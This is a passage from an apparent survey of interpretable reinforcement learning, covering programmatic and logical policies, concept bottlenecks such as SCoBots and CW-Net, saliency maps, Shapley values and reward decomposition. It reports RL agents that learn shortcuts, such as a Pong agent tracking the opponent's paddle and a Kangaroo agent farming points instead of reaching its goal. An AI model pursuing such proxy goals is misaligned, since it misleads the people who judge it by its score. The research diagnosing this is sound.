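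Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, go further and let a coding agent read the environment's source code. The agent can work out from the reward function and the equations of motion which actions should earn high rewards, and use trial runs mainly to check its program. They report that the resulting policies match or beat those from conventional reinforcement learning with far less experience. The approach requires an environment whose rules exist as code, as they do for most benchmarks in this field but not for sepsis treatment in a hospital.

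A policy written in Python can express almost anything, but nothing in the language keeps it short. ProRL's depth limit guarantees that a program fits on a page. A program written by a language model has no such guarantee, so someone has to read it to find out whether it is readable. The designer also decides what the program can observe, and in the Atari experiments a separate tool supplied the list of objects ("Giving the rules inputs that people can name").

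### Formulas for smooth control

Robots and vehicles often need continuous outputs, such as motor torque. A formula can provide these without the thousands of leaves that VIPER's decision tree used for the half-cheetah runner.

Deep symbolic policies, which Landajuela and colleagues introduced in 2021, are a well-known example of policies written as formulas. A neural network generates formulas one symbol at a time from a fixed list of operators, variables and constants. Each formula controls the agent for some episodes, and training makes the network more likely to generate formulas like the best ones. The network is used only during the search, and the final policy is a formula.

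The operators available to the search limit which formulas it can find. With only addition and multiplication, a formula can combine a joint's angle and speed, but it can only roughly approximate a regular rhythm. Adding operators allows more kinds of formulas but makes the search harder. It can also produce formulas that are short but hard to interpret, like the Mountain Car rule of Dhebar and colleagues, which divides by the square of the position.

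Ahmed and colleagues use a language model to write features for controlling simulated robots. Each feature is a short formula for a meaningful quantity, such as the angle of the back thigh. Each motor's torque is a weighted sum of these features, and a random search adjusts the weights to raise the return. To give the legs a common rhythm, the features can include sin(ωt) and cos(ωt), where t is the time since the start of the episode.

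On nine of ten robot tasks, the resulting controllers outscored methods that plan ahead with a learned model. They are also compact. A controller with 20 features would need only 120 weights to drive a half-cheetah robot's six motors. However, a reader who understands each feature may still find it hard to predict how the robot will move.

### Logical rules about objects

Logical rules help most when a situation contains many similar objects. Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, use a simulated road junction with up to fifteen vehicles. A rule in their vocabulary could look like this:

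```
slower  if  some vehicle V is in front  and  V is closer than 20
```

The variable V stands for any vehicle, so one rule covers all of them. A tree would have to repeat both tests for each vehicle, and it would need new branches if more vehicles appeared.

Veronese and colleagues use logical rules to describe how a neural network drives. The network still does the driving, so the rules are a post hoc explanation. The researchers first write predicates, which are statements that can be true or false of a situation, such as "this vehicle is crossing" or "this vehicle is in my lane". They translate each recorded state into predicates and pair it with the action that the network chose. Inductive logic programming, a method that learns logical rules from examples, then searches for the shortest set of rules that gives the chosen action and excludes the others.

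Under the rules for a fully trained driver, speed depends mainly on the distance to crossing vehicles, and the car goes faster only when nobody is in the way. No predicate covers the speed of other cars, so the rules leave out information that may matter, like the Pong tree without the opponent's paddle. If the network reacts to those speeds, the rules will either attribute the behaviour to a listed predicate that correlates with it or fail to explain those cases.

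To measure how well the rules fit, Veronese and colleagues define an activation rate for each action:

activation rate = (times the network took the action and the rules also gave it) / (times the network took the action)

If the network accelerated 40 times and the rules agreed in 30 of those cases, the rate is 75%. The rate shows which actions the rules describe well and which they describe badly, a difference that overall agreement would hide. But it doesn't count false alarms. If the rules also called for acceleration in 50 cases where the network braked, the rate would still be 75%, and a rule that always chose acceleration would score 100%. The rule learner discourages such rules, because its examples list the actions that the network did not take, but the rate alone doesn't show whether the rules avoid false alarms.

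A policy can also consist of logical rules. NUDGE (Delfosse et al., 2023) uses a trained network to guide the search for candidate rules, then gives each rule a weight that gradients can adjust. A made-up example for a platform game is "0.8: jump if an enemy is close to the player". This makes a nearby enemy a strong reason to jump, though a rule with a higher weight for another action could outweigh it. The reader therefore has to compare all the rules that apply, as with the scores in the three-line Mountain Car policy.

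BlendRL (2025) mixes a logical policy with a neural one. The neural part can handle quick reactions for which nobody has written suitable predicates. However, the rules no longer fully determine what the agent does, so they are an incomplete account of the policy.

### State machines and memory

To leave a tight parking space, a driver goes forward while steering one way, then backward while steering the other, and repeats this until the car is clear. Halfway between the two neighbouring cars, the right direction depends on which way the car was already moving, which a decision tree can't determine from the current distances alone.

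A state machine stores information about earlier steps through its current mode, which is one of several. Rajabpour and colleagues describe a parking policy of this type, based on 2020 work by Inala and colleagues. In mode 1, the car drives forward to the left. When the gap in front shrinks to 0.30, the policy switches to mode 2 and the car backs up to the right. Once it has cleared the car in front, the policy switches to mode 3, straightens the car and ends.

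The learning method uses a teacher that adapts to its student, as in PROPEL. The teacher looks for a sequence of actions that earns a high return and stays close to what the current state machine would do. The student groups these actions into modes and searches for conditions that explain the switches between them. Designers limit each mode in advance to one constant action, and limit conditions to comparing single measurements with thresholds. A manoeuvre that needs a gradually changing steering angle would therefore take many modes.

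Koul, Greydanus and Fern (2018) extract a state machine from a trained recurrent network, which carries a list of numbers as memory from each step to the next. Because those numbers can take endlessly many values, the method inserts small networks that compress the memory and the observations and round them to a few levels. A compressed memory of four numbers with three levels each, for example, could take at most 3⁴ = 81 values. A program then runs the policy and records which memory values occur and how each observation leads from one to another. The result is a Moore machine, in which the current state alone determines the action.

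Many of the recorded states are duplicates. A small invented machine for Pong shows how to remove them:

| State | Action | Next state if the ball approaches | Next state if the ball moves away |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | up | B | C |
| B | up | A | C |
| C | stay | A | C |

States A and B give the same action. An approaching ball switches the machine between A and B, and a departing ball moves it from either one to C. No sequence of observations can make A and B behave differently, so merging them leaves two states with the same behavior.

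The designer of a Moore machine network only has to choose how finely to round, and doesn't have to write predicates or a grammar. Rounding too coarsely merges memories that must stay separate for the policy to work, while rounding too finely leaves more states than anyone can read. The lack of a vocabulary also makes the machine harder to interpret. The observations in the invented example have names, but those in a real machine of this kind only have numbered codes. To find out what makes the machine leave a state, a person has to collect the screens that produced each code and guess what they have in common.

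## Giving the rules inputs that people can name

A decision tree can be as cryptic as a state machine with numbered codes. An Atari screen has 160 × 210 = 33,600 pixels, and a tree that works directly from the screen might first test whether pixel 4,012 is brighter than 87. Anyone can find that pixel, the twelfth in the 26th row, and check its brightness, but a reader can't tell from the test whether a bright pixel there is part of a ball, a paddle or the score. The tree would also be enormous, because the ball can appear in thousands of places.

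The usual remedy is to split the policy in two. One part, g, turns the raw input x into a list c of named features, and the other part, f, chooses the action a from that list alone:

c = g(x)  and  a = f(c)

Researchers call the list a concept bottleneck because all the information that f uses has to pass through it. If the ball's position can't be worked out from c, the policy can't react to the ball. The idea comes from image classification, where c might hold the colour of a bird's wing and the shape of its beak.

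### Object lists instead of pixels

*OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) provides a tool that lists the objects in each frame of an Atari game. The tool reads them from the console's memory, which is fast and almost free of errors. A list for Pong might put the player's paddle at height 112, the ball at 100 and the opponent's paddle at 98. Logical policies for games need similar lists as input.

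Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, build policies on these lists. Their successive concept bottleneck agents, or SCoBots, choose an action in three steps:

1. List each object's type, size, colour, orientation, and current and previous position.
2. Compute relations from the list with fixed formulas, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one.
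3. Choose the action with a decision tree that tests these relations and, if needed, the original properties.

Delfosse and colleagues first train a small network on the named features with PPO for 20 million frames, then use VIPER to train the tree to copy the network.

The relations matter because an ordinary tree needs a series of tests to compare two heights, such as those of the ball and the paddle, but only one test if it is given the vertical distance between them. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations, the trees did worse in six of nine games. Networks working from the same object lists did much worse in only one, because a network can calculate the distance itself.

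The resulting tests are easy to put into words. In one state of a skiing game, the tree steers right because the horizontal distance from the skier to the left flag is more than 15 pixels.

### The Pong agent that steered by the wrong paddle

In a sample state from Pong, the tree's choice depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles, and the ball hardly mattered. Delfosse and colleagues then found that the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball's height with a small delay, so the heights of the paddle and the ball have a correlation above 0.99. An agent that lines its paddle up with the opponent's will usually line it up with the ball too. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle a more reliable guide.

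This was not visible in the agent's score, which averaged 17.2 points compared with 14.6 for a human player, because in ordinary Pong the opponent always follows the ball. Delfosse and colleagues therefore tested their agents on two altered versions of the game. In one, the opponent plays as usual but is invisible. In the other, it stops moving after it returns the ball.

In ordinary Pong, the tree scored 107 and a standard network that worked from screen images scored 105, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 100. When the opponent was made invisible, both fell to the level of random play. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that seem to influence a network's choice, had not revealed this weakness. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, which seemed a sensible basis for play.

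The collapse is weaker evidence about the network than about the tree. A screen with a missing paddle is unlike any in training, so it could disrupt even a network that didn't rely on the paddle's position. The version with the motionless opponent is a better test because the paddle stays in view. Delfosse and colleagues cite both versions as reasons to doubt the maps.

To correct the fault, they deleted the opponent from the object list and trained the agent again. The new agent averaged 17.5 points in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 for the original, and could also play against the invisible opponent. It wins with steep shots that the opponent struggles to reach. The difference in scores is far smaller than the variation between runs, so it gives no basis for choosing between the two agents. The Pong tree of Bastani and colleagues also worked without information about the opponent's paddle.

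Delfosse and colleagues call the fault goal misalignment. It differs from the CoinRun failure, in which the agent still moved skilfully towards the wrong place. The Pong agent missed the ball, so it seems to have learned a fragile shortcut to the right goal.

Named features also make it easy to write extra rewards. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward based on her distance from the joey, and the agent then completed the level. In Skiing, they rewarded speed and progress towards the flags. The table shows average scores, where "guided" means that people removed features they thought unimportant and, in some games, added rewards:

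| Game | Unguided tree | Guided tree | Network on images | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 14.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 3,035 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −4,336 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 | 4.3 |

The network did not get the extra rewards, so the large gains in Kangaroo and Skiing are weak evidence about trees themselves. Guidance can also hurt performance, as in Boxing, where the score fell by more than a quarter. The people who pruned the features may have removed something useful.

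### A self-driving car that displays its concepts

SCoBots names the features before the agent learns to act. Engineers who already have a trained network can instead insert named features near its end. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) did this with a planner from Motional, an autonomous-vehicle company, in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, which appeared in *Nature* in September 2026. Their method is called CW-Net, short for concept-wrapper network.

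The original planner generates several candidate trajectories for the next stretch of driving. It combines each trajectory with a description of the scene into a list of unnamed numbers, z. A final layer turns z into a reward, and the car follows the trajectory with the highest reward.

The planner's designers used inverse reinforcement learning, which fits a reward that would favour observed behaviour, instead of having the planner learn by trial and error. They fitted the reward to 80 hours of expert human driving, so it measures how human-like a trajectory is rather than scoring what happens on the road.

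CW-Net replaces the final layer with two new ones:

| | Path from the candidate to its reward |
|---|---|
| Original planner | z → reward |
| CW-Net | z → concept scores → reward |

The concepts are types of scenario, such as "close to cyclist" or "approaching stopped vehicle". Kenny and colleagues trained the two layers together and left the rest of the network unchanged. They used labelled scenarios as the target for the concept scores and the original planner's choices as the target for the rewards.

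An earlier design, the prototype-wrapper network (PW-Net), bases its decisions on specific example situations instead of general types. Kenny and colleagues consider types more robust. The drawback of using them is that CW-Net can indicate that a scene resembles those labelled "approaching stopped vehicle" but can't show why.

In simulation, CW-Net drove almost as well as the original planner, with less than 1% difference on every measure. It was much worse at recognising the concepts, with average accuracy of 54%, recall of 77% and precision of 23%. If 100 scenes contained a concept, a classifier with those figures would report it in 77 of them, and also in about 258 scenes where it was absent.

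These figures come from the 2024 preprint. The MIT News article on the *Nature* version, *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, describes a training set of 130 million examples and calls the explanations accurate, but gives no error rate.

### Three stops on a test track

Kenny and colleagues put CW-Net into a real car on a closed course, with a professional safety driver at the wheel and the concept scores on a display. They describe three situations in which the driver at first misunderstood the car's behaviour.

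In the first, the car kept stopping just before a passenger pick-up zone. The driver blamed the zone, but the display showed a high score for "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car away from parked vehicles, the score fell and the car set off.

In the second, the car braked beside a traffic cone while the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" rose, although no vehicle was there. The researchers removed the cone, and the car braked at the same place with almost the same pattern of scores. This rules out the cone as the cause, but it doesn't quite prove that a phantom vehicle caused the braking, because anything else at that spot could have produced the same braking and scores. A more direct test would be to set the concept score to zero by hand and see whether the planner picks a different trajectory.

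The third situation involved a cyclist. The car stopped safely every time, which suggested that the planner had taken the cyclist into account, but the score for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed the low score and began to engage self-driving mode at lower speeds.

A later analysis showed that this caution was justified. The car's perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner lacked suitable inputs for cyclists and chose trajectories that would have hit the rider. The car stopped only because a separate, rule-based safety system overrode the planner, so someone who judged the planner by the car's behaviour would have found no fault with it.

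The low score alone could not have shown whether the planner ignored cyclists. A planner that reacts to cyclists would have produced the same display if the classifier had failed to recognise them. The driver had good reason to be careful, but the engineers still had to investigate the cause.

Kenny and colleagues then recreated the three situations online for 120 people. One group saw the concepts, and a control group saw a generic explanation instead. Participants rated how much they agreed with the driver's mistaken first idea. Average agreement was 3.37 with the concepts and 5.46 without them, a difference of about 1.6 standard deviations.

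That is a large effect, but on a fairly easy question. The explanation pointed to a different cause, and people became less attached to the original one. The ratings don't show whether they could predict the car's next move. MIT News reports that later online studies, with situations recorded on the roads of Las Vegas, did find better predictions, but it gives no numbers. Nor is it clear that drivers can use the display in time. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* (2026) counts early enough warning for reliable intervention among the things still to demonstrate. ("Whether explanations help people predict and repair agents" covers other user studies.)

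### Whether the concepts mean what their names suggest

Kenny and colleagues call CW-Net's explanations causally faithful because the reward layer receives only the concept scores. Tomov (2026), an engineer at Motional and one of Kenny's co-authors, goes further in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* and writes that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it. The cyclist test is a counterexample, since the safety system, which is separate from the planner, stopped the car while the relevant concept was almost inactive. Tomov's claim can therefore apply only to the planner.

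It didn't apply even to the planner in the pick-up zone, because that test used a variant of CW-Net whose concept scores were computed in parallel with the decision and did not determine it. The design therefore did not guarantee that the explanation was correct, although moving the car supported it.

For the standard version, the scores do determine the planner's choice. The doubtful part is whether a score contains only what its name suggests. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of two concept scores, and the planner has two candidates:

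| | Close to another vehicle | Approaching stopped vehicle | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | −1 | −10 | |
| Stop | 0.90 | 0.60 | −6.9 |
| Drive on | 0.90 | 0.62 | −7.1 |

The planner stops. A driver who sees 90% and 60% on the display will probably blame the nearby vehicle, but that score is the same for both candidates and cancels out. The decision depends only on a difference of 0.02 in the other score.

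The scenario labels can't explain that gap, because both candidates belong to the same scene and share its labels. If the scores reflected only the labels, all the candidates in a scene would get the same reward and the planner couldn't choose between them. The differences must come largely from the other half of the training, which rewards agreement with the original planner. Some of these differences may fit the name, since driving on would bring the car closer to a stopped vehicle, but nothing in the training ensures that they do.

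Researchers call this extra information "leakage". Leakage would also explain how CW-Net can drive within 1% of the original while its concept reports are often wrong. The evidence is indirect, but if the layer passed on only the named concepts, with a precision of 23%, CW-Net would probably drive worse.

SCoBots are much better protected against leakage. Their object lists and formulas are fixed before the agent learns to act, so training can't give the ball's height a second meaning. Delfosse and colleagues also left out the extra channel for unnamed information that some other concept-based agents include. A correctly named feature can still stand in for something else, as the opponent's paddle did for the ball, but a reader of the tree could see which feature the agent used and ask why.

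This protection depends on getting the object list right. OCAtari can read the list from a game console's memory, but a robot or a car needs a detector, which is usually another neural network. People can then read the rule a tree uses to move the paddle towards "the ball", but not how the detector identified the ball. If the detector mistakes a reflection for the ball, the paddle will go the wrong way even though the rule looks sensible.

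Delfosse and colleagues simulated an imperfect detector by randomly hiding 5% of objects and shifting positions by a few pixels. The agents learned about as well as before in every game except Kangaroo. However, these agents chose their actions with networks, so the experiment doesn't show how well the trees would perform with such errors. Random errors are also easier to average out than those of a detector that always misses the same thing.

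A list of objects can't describe some situations. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent has to find its way through a maze, and the positions of the ghosts and pellets don't show which corridors connect. Delfosse and colleagues leave the extension to mazes for future work. Without a feature such as "steps to the nearest safe junction", a tree has no simple way to express the rule a human player would use.

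## Explaining a policy that stays a neural network

A network that plays Ms. Pac-Man from screen images doesn't need a list of objects, and it may have learned a strategy for the maze that nobody has named. An engineer who wants to keep that network can still ask which part of the screen affected a move, what the move was for, how the agent usually behaves, and what the network computes between the screen and the move. These questions need different methods, and people easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

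*BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) sorts the papers from three surveys by what each paper tries to explain. It counts 192 on the policy as a whole (including those on decision trees and programs), 105 on single actions and only three on the agent's goals.

### Which part of the screen mattered

A saliency map is a coloured overlay that marks the parts of an image with the most effect on a network's output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, make one by blurring a small patch of the screen and running the network again. If I is the original frame and A is a blurred copy of it, the altered frame is

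I′ = I · (1 − M) + A · M

where M is a mask that is highest at the centre of the patch and fades towards 0 around it. They prefer a blur to a grey square because a square adds edges and a colour of its own. The importance of the patch is

S = ½ · Σ over actions (score before − score after)²

where the scores are the numbers that the network turns into action probabilities. The frames measure 80 by 80 pixels, and testing every fifth pixel in each direction takes 256 extra runs of the network per frame.

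Suppose three actions have scores of 2.0, 0.5 and 1.0, and blurring the ball changes them to 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0. Then S = ½ · (0.64 + 0.36 + 0) = 0.5, although the first action still has the highest score. Suppose blurring another patch raises all three scores by 1. S is then 1.5, so this patch looks three times as important. But the action probabilities haven't changed, because they depend only on the differences between scores. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) point out a similar ambiguity in networks that output Q-values. Those outputs reflect both how good the situation is and how good each action is, so a bright patch may have affected only how good the situation looks.

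Greydanus and colleagues used their maps to study a Pong agent that beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. When they watched it play, they thought it was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming for the top. But as the ball approached, the map highlighted little except the agent's paddle. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that works because the game is deterministic.

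That may be right, but the formula allows another explanation. The blur affects only the current frame, and this network also had a memory of earlier frames. If the network could work out the ball's position from memory, blurring the ball would change the scores very little, even if the policy depended heavily on it.

The method did better in a test with a known answer. Greydanus and colleagues trained networks to imitate an expert player and encoded the expert's next action in a few pixels at the top of the screen. Control networks got random values in those pixels. Both kinds of network scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. The saliency maps clearly distinguished them by highlighting the hint pixels for the networks that had learned to rely on those pixels.

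### Changing the game instead of the pixels

In most uses of saliency maps, nobody knows the correct explanation of the agent's behavior in advance. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used such maps as evidence. In 40 of them, the map was used to explain what the agent had learned. Only three were accompanied by any further experiment. One claim was that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, and it is hard to think of an observation that could refute this.

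Atrey and colleagues propose turning each claim into a prediction and testing it by changing the state of the game. A blurred patch produces a screen that the game would never show. If a researcher moves the bricks in the game's program, the new screen is one that the game itself has drawn. They tested three claims in two Atari games, Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, and Amidar, which resembles Pac-Man:

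| Claim based on the map | Change to the game | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Breakout agent aims at gaps in the wall | Moved the gap sideways, in one test with the ball and paddle | The highlighting did not reliably follow the gap |
| The Amidar agent uses the displayed score to find its way | Reset, randomised, froze or counted down the score | The agent earned less, by varying amounts, but the maps hardly changed |
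| The Amidar agent watches for nearby enemies | Moved enemies closer and farther away | Almost no effect on the highlighting |

The second result partly supports the maps. They highlighted the score, and changing the score did hurt the agent, usually by getting it killed early. However, the maps did not show which changes would hurt most. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in highlighting ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. The Breakout result is also limited, because Atrey and colleagues measured the highlighting but not where the agent sent the ball. The agent may still aim at gaps, but the map is no longer evidence that it does.

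"Exploratory Not Explanatory" (Atrey et al., 2020) concludes that saliency maps are useful for suggesting what to test, but can't explain an agent's behaviour by themselves. The Pong agent that followed the wrong paddle fits this, since researchers found its fault only when they changed the game.

Huber and colleagues compared five ways of making saliency maps on four Atari games. They checked whether the maps depend on what the network has learned, and whether degrading the highlighted parts of the input affects the network's output. These checks can identify a bad map, but a map that passes both can still mislead people about the agent's strategy.

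### Dividing the credit between inputs

Hiding one input at a time fails when two inputs can replace each other. If either of two signs is enough to make a car turn right, hiding one of them changes nothing, and both seem unimportant. Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a payoff among cooperating players, avoid this by considering every combination of inputs. The value of input i is

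φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(earlier inputs and i) − v(earlier inputs)]

where v(C) is the probability of the action when the agent knows only the inputs in C.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a car at a junction. A road sign shows the destination's direction ("right") and distance ("10 miles"). Agent A follows the direction and ignores the distance. Agent B turns right if it sees either "right" or "10 miles". Without the information it uses, each agent chooses at random.

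| What the agent can see | Chance that A turns right | Chance that B turns right |
|---|---|---|
| Direction and distance | 1 | 1 |
| Direction only | 1 | 1 |
| Distance only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For agent B, learning the direction first raises the chance of a right turn by 0.5, while learning it second adds nothing. The direction's credit is the average, 0.25, and the distance gets 0.25 in the same way. For agent A, the direction adds 0.5 in either order and the distance never adds anything, so the direction gets all the credit. In both cases the values add up to 0.5, the difference in the chance of a right turn between seeing the whole sign and seeing none of it. Beechey and colleagues prove that Shapley values are the only way to divide the credit that has this property and meets their other conditions for fairness, such as giving the same credit to two inputs that always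 make the same contribution.

The two agents behave identically when they can see the whole sign. Their explanations differ only because of what they would do if part of it were missing, which an ordinary policy doesn't define. Beechey and colleagues define this behavior by averaging the policy's action probabilities over all the states the agent visits in which the known inputs have the same values. Another common approach is to draw the missing inputs from their usual range, regardless of the known ones.

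The choice matters a great deal for the Pong agent, because its opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that the height of one nearly determines the height of the other. Beechey and colleagues' averaging would give the two inputs almost equal credit even if the policy used only the paddle. Independent draws always give zero credit to an input the policy doesn't use, so they would reveal that the policy ignores the ball. But they also produce screens on which the ball and the paddle are far apart, which rarely happens in play, and the network's output for such screens may mean little. Beechey and colleagues mainly use the first approach, but the second would probably be better for an engineer checking whether a policy relies on shortcuts.

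They also separate the reasons for an action from the reasons for its result. In their example, the roads to the left and right are equally long, so the sign's direction gets credit for the right turn but none for the length of the journey. Earlier work often did not make clear which of the two it was explaining.

Exact Shapley values quickly become impractical to compute as the number of inputs grows, because n inputs have 2ⁿ combinations. Sixteen inputs have 65,536 combinations, and thirty have more than a billion. In practice, researchers estimate the values from samples, and *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is about such estimates.

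### Shapley values beside a decision tree

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) combines Shapley values with copying a network into a simpler policy. For Atari games, a neural network first compresses four frames into 16 numbers. Qian and colleagues run the trained policy for 1,000 episodes and record these numbers with the action taken. They calculate a Shapley value for each number in each state, then fit three kinds of student to the recorded actions: a decision tree, a single linear formula, and a logistic regression, which computes a score for each action as the three-line Mountain Car policy does.

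The Shapley values play no part in fitting the students, so they only accompany the tree as a commentary. The copying itself is plain behaviour cloning. The table gives each student's return as a percentage of its teacher's, for teachers trained with PPO and with a deep Q-network (DQN):

| Task and teacher | Tree | Logistic regression | Linear formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
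| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| Road Runner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| Road Runner, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| Lunar Lander, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |

The linear formula does badly because it produces one number and rounds it to an action number. This treats action 7 as a compromise between actions 6 and 8, although the numbering is arbitrary. Fidelity is again a poor guide to return. In the last row, the tree agreed with its teacher in 78% of states and the logistic regression in 73%, but the logistic regression's return was over four times as high.

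The Atari trees are hard to understand for a different reason. The tree for the PPO teacher in Ms. Pac-Man begins by testing whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, and nobody knows what feature 13 stands for. Qian and colleagues had a language model put one of the tree's decisions into words, and its explanation was that the agent took action 7 because feature 13 was above its threshold and two other features were below theirs. The printed trees also stop at three levels, so readers don't see the full trees that earned the returns in the table.

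Lunar Lander works better because its inputs are physical quantities. The Shapley values show that vertical speed influenced every teacher the most, which makes sense because the craft has to land softly.

Qian and colleagues also ran a study in which 50 people used the Ms. Pac-Man tree to work out its action in four states and then rated their trust in it. The listed questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12. Unless the missing values count as zero, nobody could get past the printed tree's first test. Most of the listed values are also in the thousands, while the thresholds in the paper's worked example are 0.81, 1.97 and 20.08, so the questions may belong to a different version of the tree. Even with consistent questions, the study would measure whether people can follow a tree, not whether the tree helps them predict the network. ("Whether explanations help people predict and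 repair agents" covers studies that compare explanations.)

### What the action was for

Knowing which inputs led to an action doesn't explain its purpose, as with the left push in Mountain Car. Reward decomposition addresses the purpose more directly. Atrey and colleagues mention it as an alternative to saliency maps and credit it to *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis and colleagues, 2019).

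Designers often build a reward from several parts, such as a bonus for landing and a charge for fuel. An ordinary agent learns one Q-value for the total. With reward decomposition, the agent learns a separate Q-value for each part and takes the action with the highest sum:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

All the parts have to describe the same future behaviour. When the agent moves to a new state s′, the learning target for part c is therefore

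r_c + γ · Q_c(s′, a*)

where a* is the action with the highest total in s′. If each part used its own best action instead, the fuel value would describe a flight with the engines off and the landing value a flight with the engines on. Their sum would not describe any flight the agent could make.

Suppose a lander is descending a little too fast, and the agent has learned these values:

| Part of the reward | Fire main engine | Do nothing | Difference |
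|---|---|---|---|
| Safe landing | 62 | 40 | +22 |
| Crash | −8 | −25 | +17 |
| Fuel | −12 | −3 | −9 |
| Closeness to the pad | 10 | 14 | −4 |
| Total | 52 | 26 | +26 |

The agent fires the engine, which loses 9 points for fuel and 4 for position but gains 22 for a better chance of a safe landing. That gain outweighs both losses even without counting the lower risk of a crash. Juozapaitis and colleagues call the shortest list of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages a minimal sufficient explanation. Here the only item on the list is the better chance of a safe landing, which a pilot would recognise as a reason to fire the engine.

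The method needs a reward with several meaningful parts. Mountain Car's reward (−1 per step) and CoinRun's (10 points for the coin) each have only one. The Q-values are also estimates, and a network's estimates can be misleading once the environment changes, as the CoinRun critic's were. A policy-gradient agent such as PPO doesn't choose actions by comparing Q-values, so someone would have to learn the separate values afterwards. They would then be a post hoc explanation that might not match how the agent chooses its actions.

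Even accurate values show only what the agent can expect to gain, not how it will try to get it. Saulières lists a method by Rietz and colleagues that adds some of this information by combining reward decomposition with a policy divided into subtasks.

### Choosing which moments to watch

Another way to learn how an agent behaves is to watch it, but most of what it does is routine. HIGHLIGHTS, a 2018 method by Amir and Amir, picks out short clips for people to watch. It rates each state by the gap between the best and the worst action:

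importance(s) = max over a of Q(s, a) − min over a of Q(s, a)

For an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value, this is the quantity VIPER uses to weight its training data. In an empty corridor, Ms. Pac-Man's best and worst moves might be worth 50 and 49, a gap of 1. At a junction with a ghost nearby, they might be worth 50 and 5, a gap of 45. The summary would show the junction, with a few steps before and after it. Since the most important states often resemble one another, a variant of the method also requires the clips to differ.

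Such a summary shows how the agent handles dangerous moments but reveals little about its ordinary play. The choice of clips also depends on the agent's own estimates. If the network wrongly gives every action in a state about the same value, the state gets a low rating and the summary leaves it out. For example, if the scores of the self-driving planner that lacked suitable inputs for cyclists hardly changed when a trajectory would hit the rider, a summary based on those scores would probably have skipped the cyclist.

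Users can avoid this problem by choosing the situations themselves. Rachum and colleagues describe ASQ-IT, a system that lets a user ask for all clips where a car starts in lane 1 behind another vehicle and ends in lane 4. They also propose a way to measure a pattern of behaviour numerically. For example, an engineer who worries that a warehouse robot speeds up towards people could collect 500 states with a worker ahead and average the policy's probability of accelerating across them.

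Such a number can reveal faults that no single action shows. Rachum and colleagues imagine a music service that plays "The Final Countdown" in response to 10% of all requests. Any one of those choices might be reasonable, so explaining it would not reveal the fault. But because the set of states is fixed, the number doesn't show how often the agent reaches those states. *BXRL* defines the problem and supplies a driving simulator for studying it, but leaves the explanation methods to later work.

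### Reading the network's intermediate numbers

None of these methods shows what the network computes between receiving a state and choosing an action. To investigate this, researchers record its activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates for each state. Without changing the network, they then train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict a human concept from the activations. If the probe succeeds on new states, the activations contain information about the concept in a form that is easy to extract.

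The best-known example is a study of AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) tried to predict many human chess concepts from the network's activations. Many of the concepts came from Stockfish, a conventional chess program with hand-written rules for evaluating positions. Predictions for many concepts improved as AlphaZero trained, so its network came to carry information that human players would recognise.

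A probe can find a concept in AlphaZero's network without showing that AlphaZero uses it to choose its moves. Suppose a small Pong network calculates two numbers, h₁ for the distance between its paddle and the ball and h₂ for the opponent's height, and scores the action "up" as 2·h₁ + 0·h₂. A probe can read the opponent's height from h₂ perfectly, but the policy never uses it. Changing h₂ by hand would reveal this, because the score would stay the same, while changing h₁ would alter it. Researchers call such a change an intervention. It is stronger evidence than a probe because it tests whether the information affects the action, not just whether it is present.

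### Editing a plan inside a Sokoban agent

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses both kinds of evidence to study an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent had no built-in model of the game for looking ahead. Earlier studies had found that it did better with extra time to compute, which suggested planning but could have had another cause.

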